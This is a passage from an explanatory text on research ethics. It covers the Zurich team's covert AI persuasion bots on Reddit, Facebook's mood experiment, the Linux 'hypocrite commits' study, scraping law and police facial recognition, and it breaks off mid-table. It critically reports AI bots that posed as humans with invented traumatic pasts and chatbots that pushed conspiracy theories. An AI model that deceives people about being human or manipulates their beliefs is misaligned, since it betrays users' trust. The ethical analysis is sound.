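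### Which details carry the moral weight?

| Detail | Zurich team | OpenAI | Velez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they studied | Forum members who knew nothing of it | Testers who knew their task | Volunteers who knew they might meet persuasion |
| Who seemed to be arguing | A human being, often with an invented past | Nobody; testers rated written replies | A chatbot |
| Personal data | Guessed from people's past posts | Not needed | Supplied by the participants |
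| Effect on the forum | AI comments in live debates | None | None |

The lack of consent only partly explains the objection to the Zurich experiment. OpenAI also didn't ask the people who wrote the posts it used, but its test did nothing to them beyond reusing what they had published. Changing the details of the Zurich experiment one at a time shows what else matters.

If the Zurich accounts had disclosed that they were AI, the forum's members could have ignored them or argued with them for fun, and most of the objection would disappear. Members had agreed to let others try to change their minds, much as poker players agree to let others bluff. But they had not agreed to be misled about who was speaking, and the forum's rules entitled them to expect a human.

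The bots' invented pasts make the deception worse. In a debate about sexual violence, readers treat a man's account of his own abuse as evidence because they think it happened. A real survivor might also reply with a painful story of his own. An unlabelled bot that argued about housing prices without claiming any experience would have deceived its readers much less.

The failure to ask the moderators is almost as serious. The design required keeping the study secret from the members, but the moderators could have known about it without affecting the results. They said they would have refused. That would have stopped the experiment, but a refusal doesn't make consent impracticable in the way that a patient's unconsciousness does.

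Bertrand and Mullainathan didn't ask anyone's permission either, but they were testing whether employers wrongly discriminated, and an employer has no right to keep that hidden. The members of r/ChangeMyView were not suspected of any such wrong, and their unpaid work had built the forum that made the experiment possible. The political scientist Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, found the exploitation of that work more upsetting than the false claim to the model that the members had consented.

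That false statement seems to have wronged nobody by itself, since every forum member would have been in the same position without it. It matters as evidence that the researchers knew consent was an obvious question.

The profiling is also objectionable. Each post was public, but few people who mention their town in one discussion and their age in another expect a stranger to combine these details and use them in an argument. The small number of comments is a reason to think the researchers did less damage to the forum, but it has no bearing on whether they wronged the people they deceived.

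Researchers also disagree about how much damage the experiment did. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. If the members' trust was already misplaced because other people's bots were probably there, that would be a good reason to warn them, which the team could have done without fooling anyone.

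Deception itself can be acceptable when people agree to the risk of it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for conspiracy theories to some of the 3,996 participants, who came to believe the theories more. This material was arguably worse than anything the Zurich team posted, but the participants had joined a study, been warned that information might be inaccurate, and received a correction at the end, which reversed the effect. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political argument, withheld only its specific aims and explained them afterwards.

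### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Several researchers compared the Zurich experiment with a Facebook experiment that provoked a similar outcry in 2014. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether people catch moods from their friends' posts. For a week in January 2012, they altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. In one experiment, each post from a friend that contained a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. The other did the same to posts with negative words. Users could still find every post on their friends' pages.

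People who saw fewer positive posts used about 0.1 percentage points fewer positive words in their own posts and 0.04 points more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts showed the opposite pattern. These effects are tiny for any one person, though Kramer and his colleagues noted that across all of Facebook they could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Word counts are a crude measure of mood, since someone may write less cheerfully to fit in.

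The three researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Hardly anyone who accepts such a policy knows that a company may try to alter their mood, and Forbes reported that Facebook did not mention research in its policy until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics committee did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data itself. The journal that published the study later issued a statement of concern about the lack of consent and the lack of a chance to opt out.

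Even so, the Facebook study was less serious than the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Every post that users saw was genuine, and Facebook already left most of the available posts out of people's feeds. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, said in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) that the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal". The most troubling detail in the Facebook study is that, in one arm, the researchers removed friends' good news to see whether users would become gloomier. Among so many people, a few were probably already depressed.

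Facebook's defenders replied that companies vary their feeds every day. If Facebook may change what everyone sees without asking, they argued, it can hardly be worse to change what some people see and measure the result. But a practice isn't right just because it is common. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research argued instead that companies experiment with even less oversight than scientists and should have to disclose what they do. The defenders' argument is stronger when nobody objects to the changes themselves.

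### Accepting either policy but not the comparison

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who had defended company experiments of this kind, tested the argument with Patrick Heck, Christopher Chabris and others in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). They ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by getting doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a tube into a vein. Some participants read that he would print the steps on the doctors' badges, and others that he would hang up posters listing them. A third group read that he would randomly assign patients to doctors with badges or rooms with posters, then keep whichever worked better.

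Most people thought it appropriate to adopt the badges or the posters for everyone, but many objected to an experiment comparing the two. The same pattern appeared in many of the other scenarios, which ranged from poverty relief to self-driving cars. Better-educated people and relevant professionals responded this way as much as anyone else. Meyer and her colleagues found several partial explanations. Some people seemed to think that a policy needs consent if it applies to half a group but not if it applies to everyone, and others thought that experts should already know what works.

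If these people really accept both policies, their objection looks like a mistake. Every patient in the comparison receives a method the director could have imposed on all of them. If he guesses instead, he may choose the worse method and never find out, and later patients will die from infections the comparison could have prevented.

Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that the averages could be misleading. Suppose that 30 people in every 100 object only to badges, 30 object only to posters, and 40 object to neither. In a survey about either policy, 30% will object to it. But 60% will object to an experiment comparing the two, because it includes a policy they dislike, even if nobody minds experiments as such. Meyer's group then asked the same people to rate all three options, and many rated the comparison below even the policy they liked less. The critics' explanation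 therefore accounts for some of the effect but probably not all of it.

A different reply is that an experiment requires something extra of people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said that taking part in a study is "providing a service", so people must know about the risks even if those are low. This is a good reason to object if researchers take extra blood samples or choose a treatment in order to learn from it. It is a weak objection in the hospital, where patients do nothing they wouldn't otherwise have done and the director is trying to protect them. A notice in the ward that the hospital compares its safety measures would probably be enough.

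Meyer's argument justifies an experiment only if each of its arms would be acceptable as an ordinary policy. Nobody may pose as a rape survivor throughout a forum, so choosing at random which debates to do it in doesn't make it permissible. One arm of the Facebook study showed people fewer gloomy posts, which a company might reasonably do for everyone. Another showed people less of their friends' good news, which would be much harder to defend as a general policy.

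### When research codes allow a waiver

The main research codes don't treat consent as an absolute requirement. Under the Common Rule, which governs research funded by most American federal agencies, an ethics committee may waive consent if a study meets these conditions:

1. The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver.
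3. If they use private information that identifies people, they could not practicably do the study without it in that form.
4. The waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give people the relevant information afterwards.

The 2016 international guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences also require the research to have important social value. The American Psychological Association's code has stricter rules for deception. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress, and they must explain any deception by the end of data collection and let people withdraw their data.

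The CV study plausibly meets the Common Rule's conditions, although the researchers could hardly have told each employer afterwards without embarrassing individual recruiters. The American rules did not cover the Zurich experiment, which would have had trouble meeting several of the conditions. The university thought the risks minimal, while Fiesler denied that manipulating people by deception could be "low risk". Whether the waiver harmed members' rights depends on whether they had a right to know they were talking to a machine, and the rule leaves the committee to judge that.

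The second condition is the easiest to abuse, because almost any study is easier without consent. The Belmont Report warns committees to distinguish cases where disclosure would invalidate the research from cases where it would only inconvenience the researcher. In the Zurich study, telling members which comments came from AI would have invalidated the results, but asking the moderators for permission would at most have inconvenienced the researchers.

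Emergency trials need a separate exception because the risk to a patient whose heart has stopped is far from minimal. American regulators allow these trials without consent if the condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient might benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will run and announce it publicly before it starts. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that research on online communities may need similar consultation, because individual consent doesn't address harm to a group. Researchers who consult a community have to be willing to go elsewhere if it refuses, as the moderators of r/ChangeMyView would have.

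## Why is a lawful study not always ethical, nor an unlawful one always wrong?

The Common Rule is part of American law, so a study that meets its conditions for a waiver of consent is lawful in that respect, but that does not settle whether it is right. Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak (2026), in *Research Ethics*, write that many ethics classes teach the difference between ethics and law early. The two overlap a great deal. Stealing, for instance, is illegal and almost always wrong, though the same classes discuss people who steal to feed the poor.

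### Why law and morality come apart

Law covers only part of morality. When Anna came upon the accident on her way to meet her friend, both of her options were lawful in England and in most American states. Missing coffee with her friend would have broken no law, and a stranger with first-aid training could legally have walked past the victims. Legislators set only a minimum because enforcing more would be expensive and intrusive.

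The legal minimum varies from country to country. In France it is a crime to leave a person in danger when one could safely help, so walking past the victims would be a crime there but not in England. Since 1990, British law has allowed scientists to experiment on human embryos for up to 14 days, while German law forbids research that destroys them. Knowing which country a laboratory is in doesn't settle whether its embryo research is ethical.

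Courts also need proof of what people agreed, so in England an agreement to sell a house is binding only if it is in writing. A seller who shakes hands with one buyer and then accepts a higher offer from another breaks his word without breaking the law.

Legislators write rules for the situations they know about. Congress did not require ethics committees to review research until 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. When Saul Krugman began infecting children at Willowbrook in 1956, no federal statute required anyone to review his plan. A law can also cover conduct that legislators did not foresee. Congress enacted the main American law against hacking in 1986, before the web existed, and companies later used it against people who collected data from public web pages.

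Some wrong acts should be legal even when legislators foresee them. In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagined a man who wins a lottery fairly, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Waldron thought the man may be acting wrongly and still have a right to do it. On his account, a person's right to do something gives others a reason not to interfere, but doesn't give that person a reason to do it. If rights protected only morally correct choices, people would be free to decide little beyond trivial matters. A scientist may likewise have a right to publish a paper that will needlessly humiliate a small community. A law against such papers would let officials decide what scientists may publish, so we can oppose the law and still think she should not publish hers.

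Law can also require or permit serious injustice. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1958, and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), that a rule's validity depends on whether it was made in a way the legal system recognises, such as by a vote in parliament, so a valid rule can be unjust. Hart discussed a German woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and reported him in 1944 for insulting Hitler. He was sentenced to death under Nazi law but was sent to the front instead. When she was tried after the war for depriving him of his freedom, she argued that she had acted lawfully.

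The German jurist Gustav Radbruch held that extremely unjust statutes are not law at all, which would defeat her reply. Hart thought it more honest to admit that the statute had been law but was too wicked to obey. He thought that if people wanted to punish her, they should pass a retroactive law and accept that this, too, was an evil. Radbruch and Hart agreed about what she should have done. Hart's description has the advantage of leaving open whether to follow a law even after we know what the law is.

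### The Linux study

Linux is a free operating system that runs most web servers and, as the core of Android, most smartphones. Anyone may propose a change, called a patch, to its central part, the kernel. Experienced developers called maintainers, some of whom work in their spare time, review each patch before accepting it.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a security flaw past these reviewers. They designed small patches that fixed a minor problem while quietly creating a worse one, and called them "hypocrite commits". According to a statement by the programme committee of a leading security conference, IEEE S&P (2021), they sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. One was unrelated and was sent by accident, one was valid and entered the kernel, and three contained bugs. The maintainers accepted none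 of those three, though not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs.

The conference's four reviewers all recommended accepting the paper, though one briefly raised an ethical concern that nobody followed up. When Lu and Wu publicised the abstract in November 2020, several people objected to the experiment, and the conference chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics committee. The committee decided that the study was not research on human subjects and therefore fell outside its authority, so the conference kept the paper. The committee ruled at least three months after the patches had gone out, and the conference later found that the researchers had given it too little detail, so its decision was not approval in the ordinary sense.

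The ruling depended on the definition of a human subject. The Common Rule, as quoted in *No Humans Here* (Pater, Fiesler and Zimmer, 2022), defines one as a living individual "about whom" a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Wu and Lu interacted with the maintainers, but they said that they were studying the patching process, not individuals' behaviour, and that they collected no personal information. Similarly, an inspector who times how long a hospital takes to answer its telephone learns about the hospital, even though a receptionist answers.

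One could just as accurately describe the study as a test of whether particular people would notice a planted bug. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, think that the researchers and their ethics committee both missed the connection to human subjects. The conference's programme committee never agreed on that point, but it did agree that the study had violated people's autonomy, because this does not depend on how anyone classifies the research. Strangers deceived the maintainers and wasted their time, whether the resulting information was about them or about Linux. As Pater and her colleagues point out, a ruling that a project has no human subjects does not show whether it is ethical.

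An ethics committee's decision may reveal little about whether a study wrongs anyone, as another study of the Linux kernel shows. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) presents a tool that finds errors in the kernel. The researchers sent the developers fixes for 32 of these errors and reported how the developers responded. Their ethics committee gave them a waiver because they would not deceive anyone. The kernel community's guidelines also state that developers consent to receiving contributions made in good faith. Both this committee and the one at Minnesota let the researchers proceed without a full review, but only the Minnesota researchers wronged anybody.

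The affair became a public scandal in April 2021, when Lu's group sent a new batch of poor patches. The group sent these in good faith, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, no longer trusted it and banned the whole university from contributing. According to a reader's count in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 developers helped recheck the university's earlier work. The conference's programme committee reopened the case and concluded that the study breached the Menlo Report, a 2012 adaptation of the Belmont principles to computing. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

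The researchers had some defenders. Replying to *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, 2021), the programmer Giacomo Tesio called the experiment "noble and brave" and accused the Linux Foundation of blaming the researchers to hide its own failures. A real attacker would not have published a paper afterwards. The danger was also real. In 2024 a developer discovered that someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of another free software project, XZ Utils, and had then hidden a back door in it. But another contributor, Willy Tarreau, had replied to Tesio that everyone already knew there were too few reviewers, and that the researchers had set traps for people who review patches in the evening instead of helping them.

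Tarreau has the stronger argument. The conference's programme committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. It also found that three rejected patches did not support the paper's main claims, so the deception produced little knowledge. Lu wrote in his letter that the team had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. But, like the Zurich team on Reddit, they could have asked a few senior people without telling the rest. One LWN reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails employers send their staff. Another replied that someone senior approves those emails, and that employees have usually accepted such monitoring as a condition of the job.

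Michael Oakes, then the university's incoming head of research, agreed that the team should have sought permission, but he thought departments rather than ethics committees should oversee computer science, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021). The Linux Foundation said more broadly that "experiments on people without their consent is unethical", according to TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*. That rule would also condemn the CV study of racial discrimination and the adrenaline trial. The conference set up its own ethics committee, which reviews worrying papers even if a university has already approved the research.

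### Collecting data against a website's terms

The Minnesota researchers had an official ruling in their favour but acted wrongly. Researchers who "scrape" websites, using software to copy data from the pages, often act unlawfully without acting wrongly. Most social media companies forbid scraping in their terms of service, the contract that users accept. Breaking a contract is not normally a crime, but it is unlawful in that the other side can sue.

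Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020), in *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, read the November 2017 terms of 116 social networking sites. Of these, 63 prohibited automated collection, 47 had a vague ban on collecting data by any method, and 14 prohibited even copying by hand. A site could fall into several groups. Only four sites mentioned the purpose of the collection in any substantial way, and none made an exception for academic research. On most sites, a medical researcher collecting posts about side effects would therefore break the same term as a swindler collecting email addresses.

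Fiesler and her colleagues concluded that breaking a site's terms is not inherently unethical, and that obeying them does not make a study ethical. For example, Samaritans Radar, an app launched by a British charity in 2014, complied with Twitter's terms when it scanned the public tweets of people its users followed and sent an alert if someone seemed suicidal. But nobody had asked the people it monitored, and the alerts could also have helped a bully find out when his target was most vulnerable. The charity closed the app after public protests.

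Suppose researchers want to know whether a job site shows women fewer advertisements for well-paid work. They need accounts that are identical except for gender, but most sites forbid fake accounts. If they ask the company for permission, it can refuse, or treat women more fairly while they are watching. Such an audit resembles Bertrand and Mullainathan's CV study, and the company has no more right to hide discrimination than the employers in that study did. Fiesler and her colleagues imagine a platform that allows research only if the findings are favourable to it. Anyone who thinks researchers should always obey a site's terms would have to accept that condition too.

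Companies have made official access to their data harder to get. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023 and charged roughly $500,000 a year for a comparable service. Meta, which owns Facebook, shut down its research tool CrowdTangle less than three months before the 2024 American elections. In contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to publicly available data for studying serious risks to society in the EU, which may include access by scraping. A company could therefore have to allow scraping for this research even if its terms forbid it.

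Some terms of service also protect users. FetLife, a social network for people interested in fetishes, forbids research without its written consent, and a member could reasonably rely on that when deciding what to post. Few people read the terms, though, so this reason for following them is usually weaker. Users' expectations matter whatever the terms say. In 2016 Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær published data from nearly 70,000 OkCupid dating profiles, including usernames and answers to questions about sex and drugs. They defended this by saying the data was already public. But a person who tells potential partners about her sexual preferences has not agreed to appear in a searchable file that her employer could download.

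Both the job site audit and the OkCupid release break a site's terms. The audit studies a company's conduct and needs little or no data about real people, while the release exposed thousands of users for a minor scientific gain. Brown and her colleagues write that the ethics of scraping "is not easy to reason about using blanket rules". They recommend considering what people expected when they posted, taking special care with children and sensitive subjects, and limiting the rate of requests so the scraper does not slow the site. University ethics committees often give little help with this, since they usually treat public data as exempt or outside their remit.

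### How American law has changed

Companies and prosecutors have most often invoked the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 against scrapers. The act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as lack of authorisation, millions of people would be criminals. A federal judge remarked in 2012 that, under that reading, a man could go to prison for describing himself online as tall, dark and handsome when he was short and homely.

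The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His conduct was corrupt, but the court ruled six to three that it did not violate the CFAA, because his job entitled him to use the database. Whether someone breaks this law depends on whether they may enter that part of the system at all, not on their purpose.

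In 2022 an appeals court applied the decision to scraping and found that the CFAA probably does not bar a company from scraping public pages against the owner's wishes (Crocker, 2022, *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*). The scraper, hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles, still lost to LinkedIn on a contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

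In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw and designed to avoid harm. It added that breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites, is not enough for a prosecution. The policy protects researchers less than a statute would, because a later administration can change it. Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* also stresses that it has no effect on lawsuits by companies.

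The most recent narrowing came in August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for a user. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) reports that the appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. This may help researchers who ask volunteers to install browser software that records what a platform shows them. But the judges limited their decision to the facts of the case, and the volunteers may still be breaking the platform's terms.

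Scraping still carries some risk under the CFAA, especially on password-protected pages. The same appeals court held in 2016 that the company Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had sent it a formal demand to stop and blocked its computers. A researcher who ignores such a demand is in a worse legal position than one who never received it, though the audit may be just as valuable.

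Fraud law is a separate problem because many useful experiments involve lying. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, discovered this while planning a study of the systems that websites use to check a visitor's age. They wanted participants to put on simple disguises and present various identity cards, to see how easily the systems could be fooled. They designed the study to avoid unauthorised access to a computer, but found that the main difficulty was that presenting false information could fall under the federal law against wire fraud or under laws on false identity.

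Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and carries a sentence of up to 20 years. A researcher who opens a free account under a false name, reads some advertisements and closes it arguably hasn't obtained money or property. That argument is weaker for one who lies to get a paid service. Some earlier writers thought researchers were safe because they don't intend to profit from the deception, but Xiao and her colleagues think the question is much harder. In May 2025, two months after they presented their paper, the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to cause any financial loss.

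The age-check study looks easy to defend morally. Its participants would know what they were doing, it would mainly aim to deceive machines, and parents and governments need to know whether those machines work. Yet it would be legally riskier than the Linux experiment seems to have been, even though that experiment deceived people who had not agreed to take part.

### How strong a reason is the law?

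Breaking the law can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong. Driving on the right is not wrong in itself, but doing it in Britain endangers everyone who relies on the law to predict where other cars will be. Participants in medical trials rely on the law too. They can join a study without investigating the doctors because they expect the doctors to follow the rules on consent and safety, even when a doctor thinks an exception is justified.

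People also judge generously when they make exceptions for themselves. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of the American students rated themselves safer than the median driver in their group. A driver who breaks the speed limit because he thinks he is unusually careful is probably making the same mistake. Lu wrote that his team had acted "with the best of intentions", and there is no reason to doubt it, but they had decided by themselves that their project was worth other people's time.

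Philosophers disagree about how much weight these reasons have. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison although he believes the jury condemned him unjustly. He argues that by living in Athens all his life he agreed to obey its laws or persuade the city to change them. Ross gave the law less weight, since he thought other duties can outweigh the duty to obey it. John Rawls argued in 1971 that citizens of a reasonably just society should obey even some unjust laws, provided the injustice stays within limits. He allowed civil disobedience, meaning breaking the law publicly and without violence, usually to change it, and accepting the legal consequences.

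Others think illegality by itself counts for almost nothing. M. B. E. Smith argued in 1973 that if the duty to obey were serious, breaking a law would be seriously wrong even when nothing else was wrong with the act. His example was a driver who goes through a stop sign on an empty road at night, which hardly anyone thinks is seriously wrong. A. John Simmons added in 1979 that most people have never agreed to obey the state, since living where they were born is not a promise. Joseph Raz also denied a general duty to obey, but thought a law has authority over us when we would do better by following it than by trusting our own judgement. On his view, a chemist may have little reason to defer to the government about household solvents, while the rest of us have much more.

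Smith's example is convincing if the driver is right that the road is empty. But a stop sign is useful partly because drivers are sometimes wrong about that, and feel just as sure when they are. So the reason to obey a law is weakest where the person breaking it can easily check that nobody will suffer and other people would agree, and stronger where that person alone decides what counts as a harm to someone else.

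Some laws give people no moral reason to obey them. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 punished people who helped slaves to escape, but it gave nobody even a weak moral reason to return a person to slavery. Terms of service are an intermediate case. They are not wicked, but companies write them in their own interest and nobody votes on them. Fiesler and colleagues cite research showing that many people nevertheless feel morally bound by them. Users have some reason to feel this way if they knowingly agreed to a reasonable term, but much less if the term's main effect is to stop outsiders from detecting discrimination.

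The Association for Computing Machinery, computing's main professional body, takes a position close to Ross's. Under its code of ethics, members should follow the rules unless they have a compelling ethical justification not to, and should accept responsibility if they break them. *Do the Right Thing* (2023) describes how many security researchers used to ignore legal restrictions entirely, while others published openly and dared companies to sue.

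Some researchers who wanted to audit job sites found a better way. In 2016, Christian Sandvig and several others sued the American government before running their experiments, arguing that the CFAA could not make such research a crime. In 2020, a federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms was not enough to make them criminals. The lawsuit took almost four years, too long for an urgent study, but it let people with no stake in the research consider the exception.

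Brown and her colleagues warn that students and staff may be personally liable for scraping that a professor supervises, and that the university's lawyers represent the university, not them. A professor who believes that an audit justifies breaking the law can accept that risk for herself, but she would need a much stronger reason to ask a doctoral student to run the scraping software.

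## Which details decide whether a technology may be put to use?

The same scraping software can copy a website's pages for a discrimination audit or for a swindler's mailing list. Most technologies can be used in such different ways that a single verdict on all their uses fails, as it does for lying. If we call facial recognition unethical, we condemn a woman who unlocks her own phone by looking at it, and if we call it fine, we approve of a government that uses cameras to identify everyone who enters a banned church.

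### One face or a whole crowd

Facial recognition software measures the features in a picture of a face and turns them into a set of numbers called a template. It calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold.

To unlock, a phone compares the face in front of it with one stored template of its owner's face. The owner chose to store it, she can use a passcode instead, and on most phones the template never leaves the device. When police scan a crowd, face recognition software compares every passing face with a watchlist, a set of pictures of people the police want to find. The passers-by did not agree to this and can avoid it only by staying away.

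The number of comparisons matters too. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger's face could unlock someone's iPhone at less than one in a million. Suppose police software were equally accurate in the street, where the light is worse and nobody poses. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, the software would compare each innocent passer-by with 1,000 faces, so his risk of a false match would be about 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1%.

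Now suppose that 100,000 people walk past the cameras, and 10 of them are on the list:

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

If the software also recognises 9 of the 10 listed people, the police receive about 109 alerts, of which 9 are right. Each alert therefore has only about an 8% chance of being right, even though the software correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent people. People easily confuse these two percentages, but only the first depends on how rare listed people are in the crowd. If 100 listed people came instead of 10, about 90 alerts would be correct and 100 false, so nearly half would be right. Police will therefore stop fewer innocent people for each wanted person they find if they use the software where they have good reason to expect wanted people.

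### Changing the details of a police operation

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force's own procedure allowed at most one false alert per 1,000 faces, or up to 500 across those events. The results on a busy shopping street in Cardiff in December 2017 were much better than in the invented example. Eight of the ten alerts were correct, and they led to two arrests.

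The police can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they want. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-match rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, so that there are about 10 false alarms instead of 100, but the software now recognises only 6 of the 10 listed people instead of 9. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the three additional people it misses are shoplifters or are planning a murder. The manufacturer usually suggests the threshold, but someone who knows the purpose of the operation has to judge whether it suits that purpose.

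An average error rate can also hide unfairness. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 passers-by belong to an ethnic minority whose faces the software misidentifies 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.05% for everyone else. It would raise 60 false alarms in the minority and 40 among the other 80,000 people. The total is still 100, but each member of the minority is six times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

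Who is on the list matters at least as much. The South Wales police lists included people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners and missing persons, but also people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. At a defence industry exhibition in 2018, one list contained people arrested there the year before. The only match was someone who had made a bomb threat at the event. Few people would object to looking for him, but if the police had listed everyone who had protested peacefully, the same cameras would have discouraged lawful protest. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the British government is considering facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. The technology would be the same as in South Wales, but the argument would be about whom the government wants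 to find and how it treats them.

South Wales Police deleted the images and templates of unmatched people at once, and deleted images that had triggered an alert within 24 hours. If the force had kept every template, an officer could have looked up months later who had attended a particular rally, including people nobody was looking for at the time. The safeguard was incomplete, though, because the force also kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days, and anyone with access to it could run it through facial recognition software later.

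In South Wales, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. This check helps, but it can still miss many errors. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials by London's Metropolitan Police and reported in 2019 on 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and 14 of those were the wrong person.

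How officers treat the person they stop therefore matters too. A polite question takes a minute of an innocent person's time. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, says that London officers kept him for at least 20 minutes after a false match in 2024 and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identity documents.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he was a few metres from the police van in Cardiff in December 2017 and had seen no sign warning him about the cameras. He sued and lost, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds. Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called this a narrow victory.

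He won mainly on the issue of police discretion. The judges found that the rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the police could use the cameras. One policy document allowed the police to list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested them. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Tomlinson (2020) explains in *Police use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful* that the force had also not properly assessed the effect on data protection or met its duty to consider equality. It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

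The judges did not hold that live facial recognition is always unlawful, and they rejected Bridges' argument that the police had used it disproportionately. His lawyer argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the police scanned, not only on Bridges. The judges answered that a negligible effect does not become weightier because it happens to many people.

This is the same dispute as the one about factory fumes, where the risk to each person is tiny but the expected number of deaths is not. The judges' answer is persuasive if the only harm is that a computer processes each face for a fraction of a second, but weaker if scanning changes how people behave. One person staying away from a demonstration makes almost no difference, but if thousands stay away, the people who still come are worse off too.

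The case limited discretion but did not specify new rules. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, issued national guidance in 2022 on who could be on a list and where forces could use the cameras. In November 2026 the government announced that it would go further, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute with specific powers and duties, and an independent body that can enforce standards. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the legislation would cover policing and some safeguarding in England and Wales, and a separate code would cover businesses. The commissioner who oversees surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition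 camera laws* reports that civil liberties groups still call the technology "indiscriminate".

"Indiscriminate" is accurate in one respect, because the cameras must scan everyone to find one person. Better rules can't change that, so people who think it decisive will oppose every version of the technology in public places. Those who think it is one reason among several will want to know the rules on lists, places and deletion.

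### Privacy as a matter of where information goes

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in a 2004 paper and in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that people care more about whether their information moves in ways that suit the setting where they shared it than about keeping it secret. Under her theory, contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of that setting. Describing a flow fully takes five details: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes. This is a better way to think about street cameras than their defenders' common argument that nobody's face is private.

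Suppose a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she drinks heavily. Sharing the information this way fits the norms of medicine. The table changes one detail of this case at a time and keeps the other four the same.

| Detail | Original flow | Changed flow | Does it fit? |
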